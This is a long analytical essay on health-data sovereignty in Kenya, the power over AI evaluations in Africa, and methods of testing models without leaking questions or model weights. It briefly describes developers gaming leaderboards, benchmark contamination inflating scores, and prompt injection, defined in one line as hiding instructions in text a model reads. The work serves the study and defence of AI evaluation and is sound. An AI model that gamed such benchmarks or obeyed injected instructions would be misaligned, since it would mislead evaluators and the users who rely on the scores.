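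Kenya signed first, on 4 December 2025. The United States committed $1.6 billion and Kenya $850 million. The newspaper People Daily reported that a separate data-sharing agreement would run for seven years. Later American payments depend on meeting agreed targets, so Kenya's data would also help secure those payments.

Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2026) describe the agreement's terms in *Health Data Protection and Governance Under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*. Kenya would supply aggregated data from its national health platforms and, "to the maximum extent practical", withhold anything that identifies a patient. The United States could use the data only for the agreement's purposes and would have to report breaches involving personal information. Kenya would remain the sole owner, and Kenyan law would prevail in a disagreement. Maleche and colleagues call this ownership without control,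 because they see no clear way for Kenya to check how the United States uses the data, get it deleted on time or prevent it from being merged with other datasets.

Munga and Mosero are more critical of how the data-sharing agreement is drafted. They find no binding limit on secondary use, whereas Maleche and colleagues read the agreement as forbidding any use beyond its purposes. Mosero is a former deputy data commissioner who worked on Kenya's Digital Health Act of 2023. That law is stricter than the local-copy rule in the data protection regulations because it requires health data to stay in Kenya, with narrow exceptions such as for patients who travel abroad for treatment. Routine sharing with another government appears to fall outside those exceptions.

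In this dispute, AI training is only a possible later use of the data. Munga and Mosero worry that Kenyan data could end up in biomedical datasets used to train AI models, or in drug research, without Kenya sharing in the gains. The likelihood of this depends on which data Kenya shares. Monthly counts of HIV tests by county would be of little use for training a model that diagnoses patients, but individual records would be valuable. The Kenyan government said it would share only anonymised, aggregated data. Munga and Mosero reply that the agreement provides for access to electronic medical record systems, and that researchers have repeatedly linked supposedly anonymous hospital data back to named people.

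### What the Kenyan courts did

Two challenges reached the High Court within days. On 11 December 2025, in a case brought by the Consumer Federation of Kenya (COFEK), the court suspended the framework only "insofar as it provides for or facilitates" the sharing of health data, as quoted in the newspaper Nation. On 19 December, it suspended the whole framework in a second case, filed by Senator Okiya Omtatah.

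In the second case, *Okoiti v Prime Cabinet Secretary And Cabinet For Foreign and Diaspora Affairs* (High Court of Kenya, 2025), the government's lawyer argued that the framework was non-binding, so Parliament did not have to approve it. The lawyer also argued that Omtatah had sued too early because nobody had begun to carry out the framework. The judge found that Omtatah had an arguable case and left the constitutional questions for a full hearing.

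The Court of Appeal lifted the second suspension on 12 May 2026 and gave its reasons in October, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports. The judges thought that patients who depended on the programme for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment might die if it stopped. The government had estimated that about 1.4 million people were at risk. The judges did not decide whether the framework was constitutional. They noted that another petition also seemed to have produced an order, so it is unclear whether the earlier bar on sharing data also ended in May.

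On 8 December 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi declared both the framework and the data-sharing agreement unconstitutional and void with immediate effect. Her main reason, according to KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya – USA Health Cooperation Framework … Unconstitutional* (2026), was that the framework, though not a treaty, was binding, and the executive could not commit Kenyans to it without meaningful public participation. Maleche directs KELIN, a Kenyan legal network that works on HIV.

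The government asked for a 30-day suspension of the ruling to hold diplomatic and legislative consultations, but the judge refused, according to ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026). An appeal is still possible. KELIN describes the ruling as based on how the government made the agreements, so a new version with similar data terms might survive if the government consulted the public first.

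The ruling came nearly seven months after the Court of Appeal let the programme go ahead. Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026) reports COFEK's argument that Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall data or oversee its use once it was abroad. Cancelling the agreement will not bring back any data Kenya may have sent in those months.

### What a state can do for its people

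The best argument for having the state hold the data is that a state can bargain with another state. The US template asked countries to spend 25 years sharing data on disease specimens, which companies can use to develop vaccines. Kenya told Devex that it had not signed a specimen-sharing agreement. Senegal's deal came with a public statement that the United States would get no access to private patient data.

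Other governments refused. Writing in *World Insights* for China's state news agency, You, Gao and Xu (2026) report that Ghana turned down its agreement in April 2026. The head of Ghana's data protection commission said ten American entities would have had access to the country's health data systems without needing its prior approval. Zimbabwe had pulled out in February, saying it had no guarantee of access to vaccines or treatments developed from its data. Zambia shelved its agreement in May after Washington tied it to a deal on minerals. Few language communities would have the chance to refuse such an agreement, and few could turn down that much money.

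However, a government quickly loses bargaining power when lives depend on the other side. Uganda accepted its agreement on 10 December 2025 because refusing would probably have cost it over a billion dollars in health aid. *Digital Colonialism* (Lerner and Barry-Jester, 2026) quotes the Ugandan lawyer Frank Ssekamwa on the choice: "If you don’t take it, you’re going to die."

People can also challenge a state's data agreements in court. A consumer group got the data-sharing parts of an international agreement suspended a week after it was signed, and a senator got the whole framework suspended eight days later. If a council of elders signed a bad contract with an AI developer, a speaker of the language who objected might struggle to find a law that the elders had broken.

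A government also has duties to everyone, including people no council represents. The Court of Appeal had to weigh patients' privacy against the risk that some would lose their treatment. A Luo body could make that judgment only for the Luo, not for a Kikuyu patient in the same clinic. If a local council refused to share its county's data, an outbreak model trained without it could miss the disease in the next county too.

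### What can go wrong when the state decides

Kenya had a storage law, a data protection law and a regulator when its ministers signed. None of them prevented the signature, because the government that makes such rules can also decide to ignore them. Private petitioners had to enforce the rules against the state. KELIN reports that the regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, sided with the Attorney General rather than the petitioners at the end and joined in asking for the 30-day suspension.

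The people whose data the agreement covered had little chance to object beforehand. The health minister, Aden Duale, promised to publish the full documents four days after the signing, according to JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026). The US State Department briefly posted five African agreements, including Kenya's, in March 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements*. A lawyer quoted in The Standard's *Suspect health deal* pointed out that individuals cannot realistically consent to an agreement between two states.

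Duale told Kenyans that "your health data is a national strategic asset", in a statement quoted in allAfrica's *Kenya*. Omtatah answered that health data belongs "to each individual", according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Omtatah Breaks Silence After Court Ruled on His Petition*. Neither position leaves much room for a community, although aggregated data can harm one without identifying anybody. Homa Bay, where Akinyi lives, has one of the highest HIV rates in Kenya. An insurer could train a model on a table of infections by county, which names no patient, and use it to charge everyone in Homa Bay more. Withholding her own record would do little to protect Akinyi. Data protection law would probably not cover the table, but CARE's ethics principle covers this kind of harm.

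Surveillance is a second danger. Maleche and colleagues list Kenya among the governments that reportedly used Covid-19 data to analyse private communications in the name of contact tracing. They argue that people who fear such uses may avoid HIV tests and treatment. A speech archive carries a similar risk because police could use labelled recordings to identify an anonymous caller. The Ogiek, who have fought the state over their land for decades, may have more to fear from a government server in Nairobi than from a university server in Europe.

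Minority languages can lose out even under a well-meaning government. If Kenya traded access to national speech data for a speech recogniser at no charge, officials would probably ask for Swahili first because it reaches the most people, while a community body for a small language would ask for something else. The problem is worse when a language is spoken across borders. A model trained on Kenyan Dholuo will also work, more or less, on the speech of Luo people in Tanzania, so Kenya could give a company a capability that Tanzanian speakers, who have no vote in Kenya, had wanted to withhold.

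The state may also be less independent of AI companies than the word "sovereignty" suggests. In *Why 'Development' Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance*, Ugwumba gives the example of Nigeria's AI strategy of April 2025. Its drafters took guidance from a Google report that recommends moving everything to the cloud, and Google, Meta and Microsoft helped create the workshop behind the strategy. Google also committed $2.1 million to support it. Ugwumba still prefers enforceable localisation rules to vague talk of development, because anyone can check whether a company has obeyed them.

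The health agreements support a limited role for the state. Governments got better terms than a community could have, and courts gave citizens a way to object, but almost every protection depended on someone outside the government being able to do so. A small people without a senator or a legal network would need the right to object written into the rules.

### Arrangements that divide authority

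The law can require a community's consent before the state grants a permit. South African biodiversity law has a similar rule for plants. A company that develops a product from a community's knowledge needs a benefit-sharing agreement with that community. Rooibos tea processors had little reason to negotiate until the state required an agreement. In 2019 the industry agreed to pay the San and the Khoi, two Indigenous peoples of the region, 1.5% of the price farmers receive for the crop.

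Kenya has a similar rule that is more relevant to language data. Its Protection of Traditional Knowledge and Cultural Expressions Act of 2016 requires outsiders to get a community's prior informed consent before they exploit its traditional stories, songs or knowledge. The Act protects communities in general, so Luo elders would not have to prove that the Luo are Indigenous. It might cover a collection of Luo folk tales, which data protection law does not cover. It would be harder to apply to Akinyi's remarks about her maize, unless she was describing a traditional remedy.

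Requiring approval from both the government and the community also lets either one block a useful project. A hospital that wanted to test a triage model on Dholuo recordings might need both a permit and the consent of elders, and either could take months. It also matters who picks the community's representatives, because a ministry that chooses the elders has probably determined whether they will consent.

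In a data trust, trustees decide who may use a dataset. They hold the rights in it and have a legal duty to use those rights for the benefit of particular people. Most legal systems do not treat data itself as property, so in practice the trustees would hold the copyright, the contracts and the only copies. If Dholuo speakers set one up, contributors would sign over the rights in their recordings, and speakers in Kenya and Tanzania would each elect some of the trustees. Developers would apply to the trustees and sign a contract. If the trustees licensed the recordings cheaply to a friend's company, a speaker such as Akinyi could sue them for breach of duty, whereas under an ordinary open licence she has nobody comparable to sue.

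A trust can represent speakers on both sides of a border, which no single government can do. But a trust deed does not override a statute, so trustees in Nairobi would have to obey a Kenyan court order to hand over recordings. Elections among more than four million speakers would also be expensive, so a trust would more likely start with the contributors to one dataset, who are easier to find but may not be typical of other speakers.

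San leaders in South Africa published a code of research ethics in 2017. They had reasons to distrust both the state and foreign scientists. Without asking the San, South Africa's state research council had patented an appetite suppressant from hoodia, a succulent that San hunters chewed on long journeys. It agreed to share royalties only in 2003, after a public outcry. In 2010 an international team published the genomes of San men with their individual consent, but without consulting San leaders, who objected to some of what the paper disclosed.

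The code calls for respect, honesty, justice and fairness, and care from researchers. It also sets out a process in which researchers submit a proposal for San approval before they start and report back during the work. The genome study shows why this process matters, because the scientists thought they needed only individual consent. A company that wanted San speech for a language model would have to explain the model to San representatives as well as to each speaker.

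The code is not legally binding, but a university ethics committee can make its approval depend on the San's agreement. This gives the code some of the state's power without letting the state make the decision. A developer who downloads published recordings does not go through such a committee. The code comes from San communities in South Africa, while most San live in Botswana and Namibia. Researchers whom the South African San turn away could apply for a permit in Botswana, where the government has long maintained that all its citizens are Indigenous.

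## Who designs and runs AI evaluations

A community that controls its recordings can refuse to supply them for a test, but if it agrees, it may still have no say in how the test works. Suppose Akinyi and her neighbours record fifty questions in Dholuo about mixing pesticide, and the company behind the phone service uses them to test its model. If the farmers have no say in the test, the company might mark an answer correct because it is fluent and on topic, even if the dose is ten times too high. It might also keep the results to itself or never repeat the test after updating the model.

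*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for working out who controls AI evaluations. It is called PAAI, after its four dimensions: power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power over an evaluation has two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what the evaluation tests and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access it runs on. Adan and colleagues also distinguish setting the rules of a test, such as what counts as harm, from contributing tasks or languages under somebody else's rules, which is all the farmers did.

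Access covers the terms on which evaluators get what they need, including who is eligible, how long access lasts and whether they run the model themselves or only see answers that others collected. Adequacy depends on both the rigour of an evaluation and how well it fits the model's intended use. A Dholuo test translated from American exam questions could be large and carefully scored but still be a poor measure of how well a model gives farming advice.

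Evaluators are independent if they can choose what to test, publish what they find, repeat the test on later models, and probe models hard without fear of losing access to them. Co-authorship does not count towards independence.

Combining the two kinds of authority gives four possible arrangements:

| | Others control the infrastructure | The evaluator controls at least part of it |
|---|---|---|
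| **Others design the test** | Extractive collaboration: the evaluator supplies data or labour | Execution without design: the evaluator runs somebody else's test |
| **The evaluator designs the test** | Dependent innovation: the evaluator cannot run or sustain the test alone | Constrained independence: only money or staff limits the evaluator |

More computing power would help a team in dependent innovation but would do little for a team in extractive collaboration, because that team would still be running tests that other people designed.

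### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately from public documents, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Project | What it did | Who designed it | Who controlled the infrastructure | African participants' independence |
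|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual joint test | Tested the safety of chat models in ten languages | Others | Others | None |
| Agentic joint test | Tested AI agents on fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity | Shared | Others | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech medical study | Tested medical models for cultural bias | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| Barcelona ultrasound study | Tested a fetal scan model on African patients | Others | Others | Not assessed |
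| Uhura | Tested science knowledge and truthfulness in six languages | African team | Others | Partial |
| AfroBench | Combined 22 datasets covering 64 languages | African team | Others | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Translated three tasks into 17 languages | African team | Others | Partial |
| Qhala critique | Criticised OpenAI's medical benchmark | African team | None used | Critique only |
| Rwandan review | Reviewed studies of AI in African universities | African team | None used | Analysis only |
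| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | Built and tested a small language model | African team | Partly African | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Measured how much speech data a recogniser needs | African team | African team | High |
| SAfriSenti | Tested models on the sentiment of tweets in five languages | African team | African team | High |

Only Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti reached high independence, and neither needed much equipment. Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation, studied speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu with about 20 hours of processor time. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for that time. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti used their own computers and some rented ones. They had no dedicated funding and relied on volunteers to help label over 115,000 tweets.

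Both teams worked with models that they had trained or adapted themselves. For Uhura, the African research network Masakhane designed a benchmark and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' online services, partly with free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team published its findings, but because the models belonged to the companies, it could see only what went into them and what came out. Either company could also have ended the team's access.

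In the Barcelona study, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans of 120 patients, and a Spanish team did the analysis. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images. A shortage of processors does not explain this division of work, because the team used a single ordinary graphics card. According to Adan and colleagues, the African sites lacked the expertise, institutional capacity and authority to evaluate the model.

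Teams can also do useful work without running an evaluation. Researchers at the Kenyan company Qhala argued that OpenAI's medical benchmark, HealthBench, gave too little attention to tropical diseases and relied on expert opinion rather than stronger evidence. They proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines but did not build it or test models with it.

In this sample, no team with design authority alone had more than partial independence. The definitions partly build in a link between independence and infrastructure, which weakens the result. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, and they acknowledge the overlap. They call a team partially independent if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone can withdraw, which almost describes dependent innovation.

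The finding also depends on how Adan and colleagues classify funding. They count a charitable grant as infrastructure that the evaluator controls, because the funder cannot easily take it back during the project. They count free credits from a cloud company as partial control at best. If they counted a grant that will soon run out as dependence, Sunbird would drop out of the top group. The sample is also small, with twelve projects drawn only from those with good public documentation, and they call their finding a documented pattern, not a statistical result.

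### Who did what in the joint tests

To check whether African projects depend on others simply because they are short of money, Adan and colleagues looked at the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members are mostly rich. Governments set it up in November 2024 to develop common ways of testing advanced AI. Kenya is the only African country among its ten members. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator.

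The network has published three joint testing exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity test in February 2025, and a July 2025 test of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Adan and colleagues made one record for each institute in each exercise, 29 in all. Only 22 of these describe a role, because the pilot's report names just the three leaders: the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore. For the two later exercises, the records show who did what:

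| Institute | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| Japan | Led and ran models | Language work only |
| Australia | Added to the design and ran models | Added to the design and ran models |
| France | Added to the design | Added to the design and ran models |
| South Korea | Language work only | Added to the design and ran models |
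| EU AI Office | Commented on the work | Ran models |
| Kenya | Language work only | Added to the design |
| Canada | Language work only | Language work and analysis |
| United States | Commented on the work | Did not take part |

Kenya's role grew between the second exercise and the third. In February 2025 its staff annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. Singapore wrote the annotation guide and ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform, Moonshot (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). By July Kenya was also writing test material. It contributed ten of the 156 tasks used in each language, all on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore ran these tasks too, and there is no record of Kenya running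 a model in either exercise.

Canada has no documented model runs either. Its staff translated and annotated Cantonese and Farsi, much as Kenya's did for Kiswahili. Canada is rich, so national income alone does not explain who ran the models. In July, the EU AI Office ran models but had no recorded part in designing the test. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names it as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations.

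Roles also changed between exercises. France contributed a cybersecurity benchmark in February without running any models, then ran its own version of the test in July. Japan showed in February that it could run tests but ran none in July, so some institutes may have stepped back by choice. Adan and colleagues cannot tell whether Kenya did, and they note that "none recorded" may mean only that a report left something out.

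An institute that runs a model can investigate faults in the test itself. In July the testers used two language models to judge the agents' behaviour and compared the results with human annotators' judgements. The instructions required the judge models to identify the type of scenario first, even though the testers already knew it. The French institute noticed this, rewrote the instructions and tried them on a model it hosted.

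Kenya had at least as much reason to experiment. Kiswahili was one of the three languages in which the judges disagreed most often with humans across most kinds of task, and one of the judges supports only English, according to its developer. Kenyan annotators could report the disagreements, but the records do not show that they could try another judge, or that giving Kenya more control would have prevented the errors.

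### The shortage of people who can judge the answers

A team with its own processors still needs people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Marivate argues that these people are now the scarce resource. Earlier language systems mostly did narrow tasks that software could roughly score, for example by comparing a translation with a reference version. A chatbot's open-ended answer has no single correct wording, so judging it takes someone who knows the language and culture well enough to assess fluency, accuracy and safety. A person who merely reads Dholuo might approve a fluent answer that gives a dangerous dose of pesticide.

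The July exercise shows how much work this involves. For Kiswahili, annotators had to assess 312 records of reasoning, tool use and final answers, from two agents that each did 156 tasks. The work also included translating the tasks and 132 tools. Adan and colleagues count four Kenyan authors on each of the two reports, apparently the same four people. Vij and colleagues had few reviewers and little cross-checking for most languages in the February exercise.

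Marivate considers several ways to reduce the number of people needed. One is to use a language model as the judge, but its training data usually contains little of the language. Another is to recruit volunteers worldwide, as the Aya project did for 65 languages with contributors from over 100 countries. Volunteers tire and drop out, and people who live abroad or have good internet connections may be overrepresented.

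A third way is to spend the annotators' time on the most informative questions. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates this from earlier results. In a common version, a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

$$P(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The information the question provides about the model's ability is

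$$I(\theta)=a^2P(\theta)\,[1-P(\theta)]$$

which is highest when the model has an even chance of getting it right. With *a* = 2, a question of exactly the right difficulty gives 1 unit of information. A question two units too easy, which the model would answer correctly 98% of the time, gives about 0.07. An annotator's time on the first question is therefore worth about fourteen times as much.

The method needs existing annotated answers, which the smallest languages lack. It also picks questions that help to rank models, and these may not be the most important for safety. If every model gets the pesticide dose badly wrong, that question does little to help rank them, but Akinyi needs to know the result.

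Marivate's paper is a critical review of selected work, mostly on African languages. It counts the languages that have benchmarks but not the people qualified to judge answers in each language, so the size of the shortage of qualified evaluators is unknown.

Scarce experts often lack strong bargaining power because testers can proceed without them. The network's pilot included results for Swahili and Yoruba with no documented African role in the analysis, and its later exercises covered Telugu although India is not a member. An institute that wants more control in return for its annotators' work has to persuade the others that a test without those annotators is not worth running.

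### What would have to change

*The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* (Deshmukh, 2026) proposes "evaluation sovereignty", under which a country's own institutions could design, audit and validate benchmarks that reflect its languages, laws, risks and priorities. AI companies would have to give up some of their freedom to choose the tests they are judged by. Deshmukh reports that 63.2% of the benchmarks that developers highlight are used by only one developer. Governments with influence over international testing would also have to share that influence. The American standards agency NIST (2026) says its AI centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in an international network's discussions of AI testing.

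A domestic institution may not be independent. If a health ministry has bought a chatbot for its clinics and also controls the institute that tests chatbots, it may prefer not to publish a bad result. Evaluation sovereignty would require the ministry to give up control over publication as well. A government could also write tests that reward models for agreeing with it.

Leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark scores, raise a similar problem of control. Banerjee and Saha (2026) argue in *AI Leaderboards Are Underserving the Global South* that good regional benchmarks already exist, such as IrokoBench for Africa and MILU for India. The operators of global leaderboards leave these benchmarks out, and no rule requires them to do otherwise. Commercial pressure tends to correct a leaderboard that fails paying customers in rich countries, but speakers of Hindi or Swahili have less leverage.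 The 58 AI practitioners Banerjee and Saha consulted consistently preferred formal governance with disclosure of conflicts of interest.

Under that proposal, operators would no longer decide alone which tests count, and they would have to disclose who funds them. Developers would have fewer opportunities to game the ranking. Deshmukh gives the example of Meta, which drew criticism for submitting a specially optimised version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a popular leaderboard. Seven of the eight computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) mentioned such gaming.

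LatamBoard, a new platform for Latin America, lets universities, public bodies, professional groups and companies contribute benchmarks. *On the missing data layer and a potential solution* (2026) argues that without regional benchmarks, public institutions cannot independently audit the foreign systems they use. The benchmarks also need authority. A medical benchmark, for example, needs the profession's backing before hospitals can rely on it when buying software, and *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) acknowledges that the region's institutions have not yet organised to provide that backing. A regional leaderboard needs someone to pay for testing each new model. AfroBench has a public leaderboard, but its future depends on credits from technology companies.

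Adan and colleagues want each participant in joint tests to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the testing, including its metrics and scoring. They would also let participants publish separately and reuse the tools they helped to build. Singapore and the UK would have to give up the final say over scoring in the parts that others lead, and some control over how the results appear. Kenya would have to find staff to run the tests and would share responsibility for mistakes. Kenya's institute already has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, which reduces the institution-building required. Judging by public information, it lacks only dedicated computing power.

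All twelve African projects also relied on resources with an end date, and IrokoBench had to combine five short-term sources. None of the company access programmes that Adan and colleagues examined renews automatically, and the commercial ones do not disclose their rules on what researchers may publish. A team that will soon need more credits from a company has a reason to soften its criticism of that company, even if nobody asks it to.

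Adan and colleagues call for multi-year funding and renewable access to models, including their internal workings when a test requires it. Companies could no longer cut off a critic by declining the next application. Funders would have less money for new projects because more of it would be committed years ahead.

Marivate suggests funding from endowments, development banks, or a share of the revenue when companies use community-owned data. An endowment would protect evaluators best, but it needs a large sum at the start. Revenue-sharing would make evaluators depend on the success of the companies they are testing.

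*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report funded by the Asian Development Bank, recommends national or regional evaluation centres to test systems for bias, language quality and accuracy in local conditions. It also recommends shared public computing facilities and training for the officials who buy AI systems. Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led campaign group, had already called in January 2025 for a feasibility study, within six months, of AI safety institutes in the Global South.

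A centre could also supply skills that local developers lack. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) covers thirteen assessments of AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, including a farming advice service in Kenya and India. One development team knew its users well, had checked its system's answers against curated questions, and had people review sensitive topics. But it had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, and no plan for handling AI incidents.

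Governments that shared a centre would have to pool money and accept findings from a body that none of them fully controlled. Speakers of smaller languages might have to wait while the centre worked on Swahili or Hausa. The centre would also recruit from the same small group of skilled annotators as universities and community projects, which could lose the few they have. An alternative is to fund people where they already work. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes Samiksha, a bottom-up evaluation in India that CIP, a non-profit, created with the data-work organisation Karya and Microsoft Research. Because Microsoft also sells AI, a project like this needs a clear rule on who may publish its results.

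### The case for keeping tests central

Developers and the institutes that lead joint tests have some good reasons to keep control, including security. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon could itself help someone make one, and any test loses value once developers train on it. Canada's safety institute generally favours openness but makes an exception for such material, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Developers also worry that each additional party with deep access to a model makes theft or leaks more likely.

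This security argument does not fit the February 2025 exercise. Both tested models had openly available parameters, and Singapore published the test questions in a public repository. Any member with suitable processors could have run the test without seeing anything secret. The argument is stronger for closed models and for tests of dangerous skills, but even there it only concerns who may see the material. Kenya could still write its own fraud tasks and keep them secret from everybody else. There are also ways to run a test without handing over either the questions or the model.

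Comparability is another reason. If every institute used its own questions, settings and scoring, nobody could tell whether a model was worse in Kiswahili or had faced a harder test. The network's guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), calls for the same scoring criteria and graders whenever evaluators compare models. It gives testers more freedom in how they obtain answers, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

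Institutes can divide tests among themselves and still score them the same way. In July 2025 South Korea chose to vary the settings and sizes of the models it tested but used the same two judge models as the other institutes. In February Japan and Australia repeated tests with slightly different computing set-ups to see whether the results changed. Sharing the work like this can make a comparison more trustworthy because it shows which results depend on one institute's equipment.

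A shared judge can also make scores less comparable if it is better at some languages than at others. The July judges disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. A multilingual test needs this check in every language, which requires the same scarce annotators.

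The last reason is cost. One institute that runs a test in ten languages needs only one platform and one team of engineers, while ten institutes would duplicate much of that work. Evaluators in poor countries may also pay more for the same test. Adan and colleagues note that low-resource languages cost more to process per unit of useful output, and that companies charge in dollars, which adds currency risk.

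These costs are manageable for small tests, as Sunbird's 20 hours of processor time suggest. AfroBench also has a shorter version, AfroBench-Lite, designed to be cheaper to run. France's evaluation institute advises teams with limited resources to decide first which decision a test will inform, then begin with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. A Kenyan team deciding whether clinics should use a chatbot could follow this advice without repeating everything Singapore does. It could test the Kiswahili and Dholuo questions that matter most to the clinics, and repeat the tests whenever the company changes the model.

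## Testing a model without handing over the data

A Kenyan team that repeats its test after every update has to keep the questions secret, or the company may train the next version of its model on them. The company also has to keep its model's parameters secret, because they cost a great deal to produce and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an announcement from a non-profit that writes software for private data analysis, explains that one side therefore has to take a risk, since either the company hands over its model or the evaluators hand over their questions.

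In practice, evaluators nearly always send their questions to the company's servers, where the company can read and log them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has instead received a leading company's unencrypted model to keep a benchmark secret. Many contracts forbid logging, and Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, a Google DeepMind announcement, that such safeguards have long kept test questions confidential. But a community in Homa Bay cannot check this, and Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, accept that questions could still enter later training data by accident.

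### What leaked questions do to a score

Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of the test items and gets all of those right. On the remaining items it performs at its true accuracy, *a*. Its measured score is then

$$m = c + (1-c)\,a$$

If *c* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.6, the score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, which is eight points too high. The inflation equals *c*(1 − *a*), so the same leak helps weak models most. It adds 14 points to a model whose true accuracy is 30% but only two points to one at 90%. Low-resource languages are where models tend to be weak, so a leaked Dholuo test could mislead people more than a leaked English one. (The formula assumes that the leaked items are about as hard as the rest.)

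A score also varies by chance, because a test contains only some of the questions that the team could have asked. For a model that gets 70% of 400 items right, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{400}}\approx 0.045$$

or about 4.5 points either way. Writing more questions shrinks this margin, and 1,600 items would halve it. It does nothing about contamination if the same share of the new items leaks. A large public benchmark can therefore give a very precise wrong answer.

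Holding questions back to keep them secret also makes the current test less precise. If the team saves 300 of its 400 questions for later years, this year's test has only 100, and its margin of error doubles to nine points.

Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that tested 31 language models and found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of them.

### Downloads and interfaces

The main ways to run a test differ in who sees what.

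| Arrangement | What the developer sees | What the data's owner sees | What can leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated download | The questions, and sometimes the answers | Who applied, and any results they send back | Everything in the download | Staff to review applications |
| Questions sent through an interface | The questions | The model's answers | Questions in the developer's logs | A fee for each query |
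| Secure room | The results | The results | Either secret, through the host | A host that both sides trust |
| Enclave | Results, if both sides agree | Answers or scores | Either secret, if the chip or software has a flaw | Legal work and code review |
| Model brought to the data | Whatever the owner reports | The model and its answers | The model | A processor and an engineer on site |
| Federated evaluation | Scores from each site | Its own site's data and results, and often the model | The model, or details about patients in very small groups | Weeks of set-up at many sites |

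With a gated download, a developer applies, accepts the owner's terms, downloads the questions and runs the model on its own machines. The owner can hold back the correct answers. *MedBench v4* (2025) describes a Chinese medical benchmark that does this, giving each user a random selection of questions and marking the model's uploaded answers on its own server. But a developer could pay doctors to answer the downloaded questions and then train on their answers. Withholding the correct answers helps even less when native speakers judge open-ended replies, because there may be no answer key.

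The other option in *MedBench v4* is an interface to a model that the developer registers and runs on its own servers. The platform sends the model random questions over an encrypted channel and receives the replies for marking. The encryption stops eavesdroppers, but the developer still receives every question in readable form.

A developer can also inflate a score without reading any questions, by submitting many versions of a model and publishing the best result. Trask and colleagues mention a leading company that tried 27 private versions on a popular leaderboard. If 27 equally good models took the 400-item test and made unrelated mistakes, the highest score would be four or five points above their true accuracy. *MedBench v4* limits how often users can submit and records which version they tested. A small team could similarly allow each company one attempt per release.

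### Secure rooms and enclaves

In a secure room, the developer brings its model to a host that already holds the test questions. The American standards agency NIST launched a programme of this kind in July 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data in an isolated environment, starting with image analysis in areas such as genomics. Both sides have to trust the host, because it may be able to see both the model and the questions. A Luo community might not want to send its questions to an American agency, while an American company might object to a host in Nairobi.

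An enclave is meant to replace the trusted host with hardware. It is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. Trask and colleagues describe a test in an enclave roughly as follows.

1. The company and the evaluator agree on the test. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts it, which gives that party the power to switch it off but no other privilege.
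2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of all the software running in the enclave. Each side compares it with the fingerprint of the software it expected.
3. Each side uploads its secret (the model or the questions) in encrypted form, along with the code to run it.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out sensitive parts, and a program then checks that those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
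5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they agreed on.

The fingerprint is hard to fake because the manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check the chip's signature.

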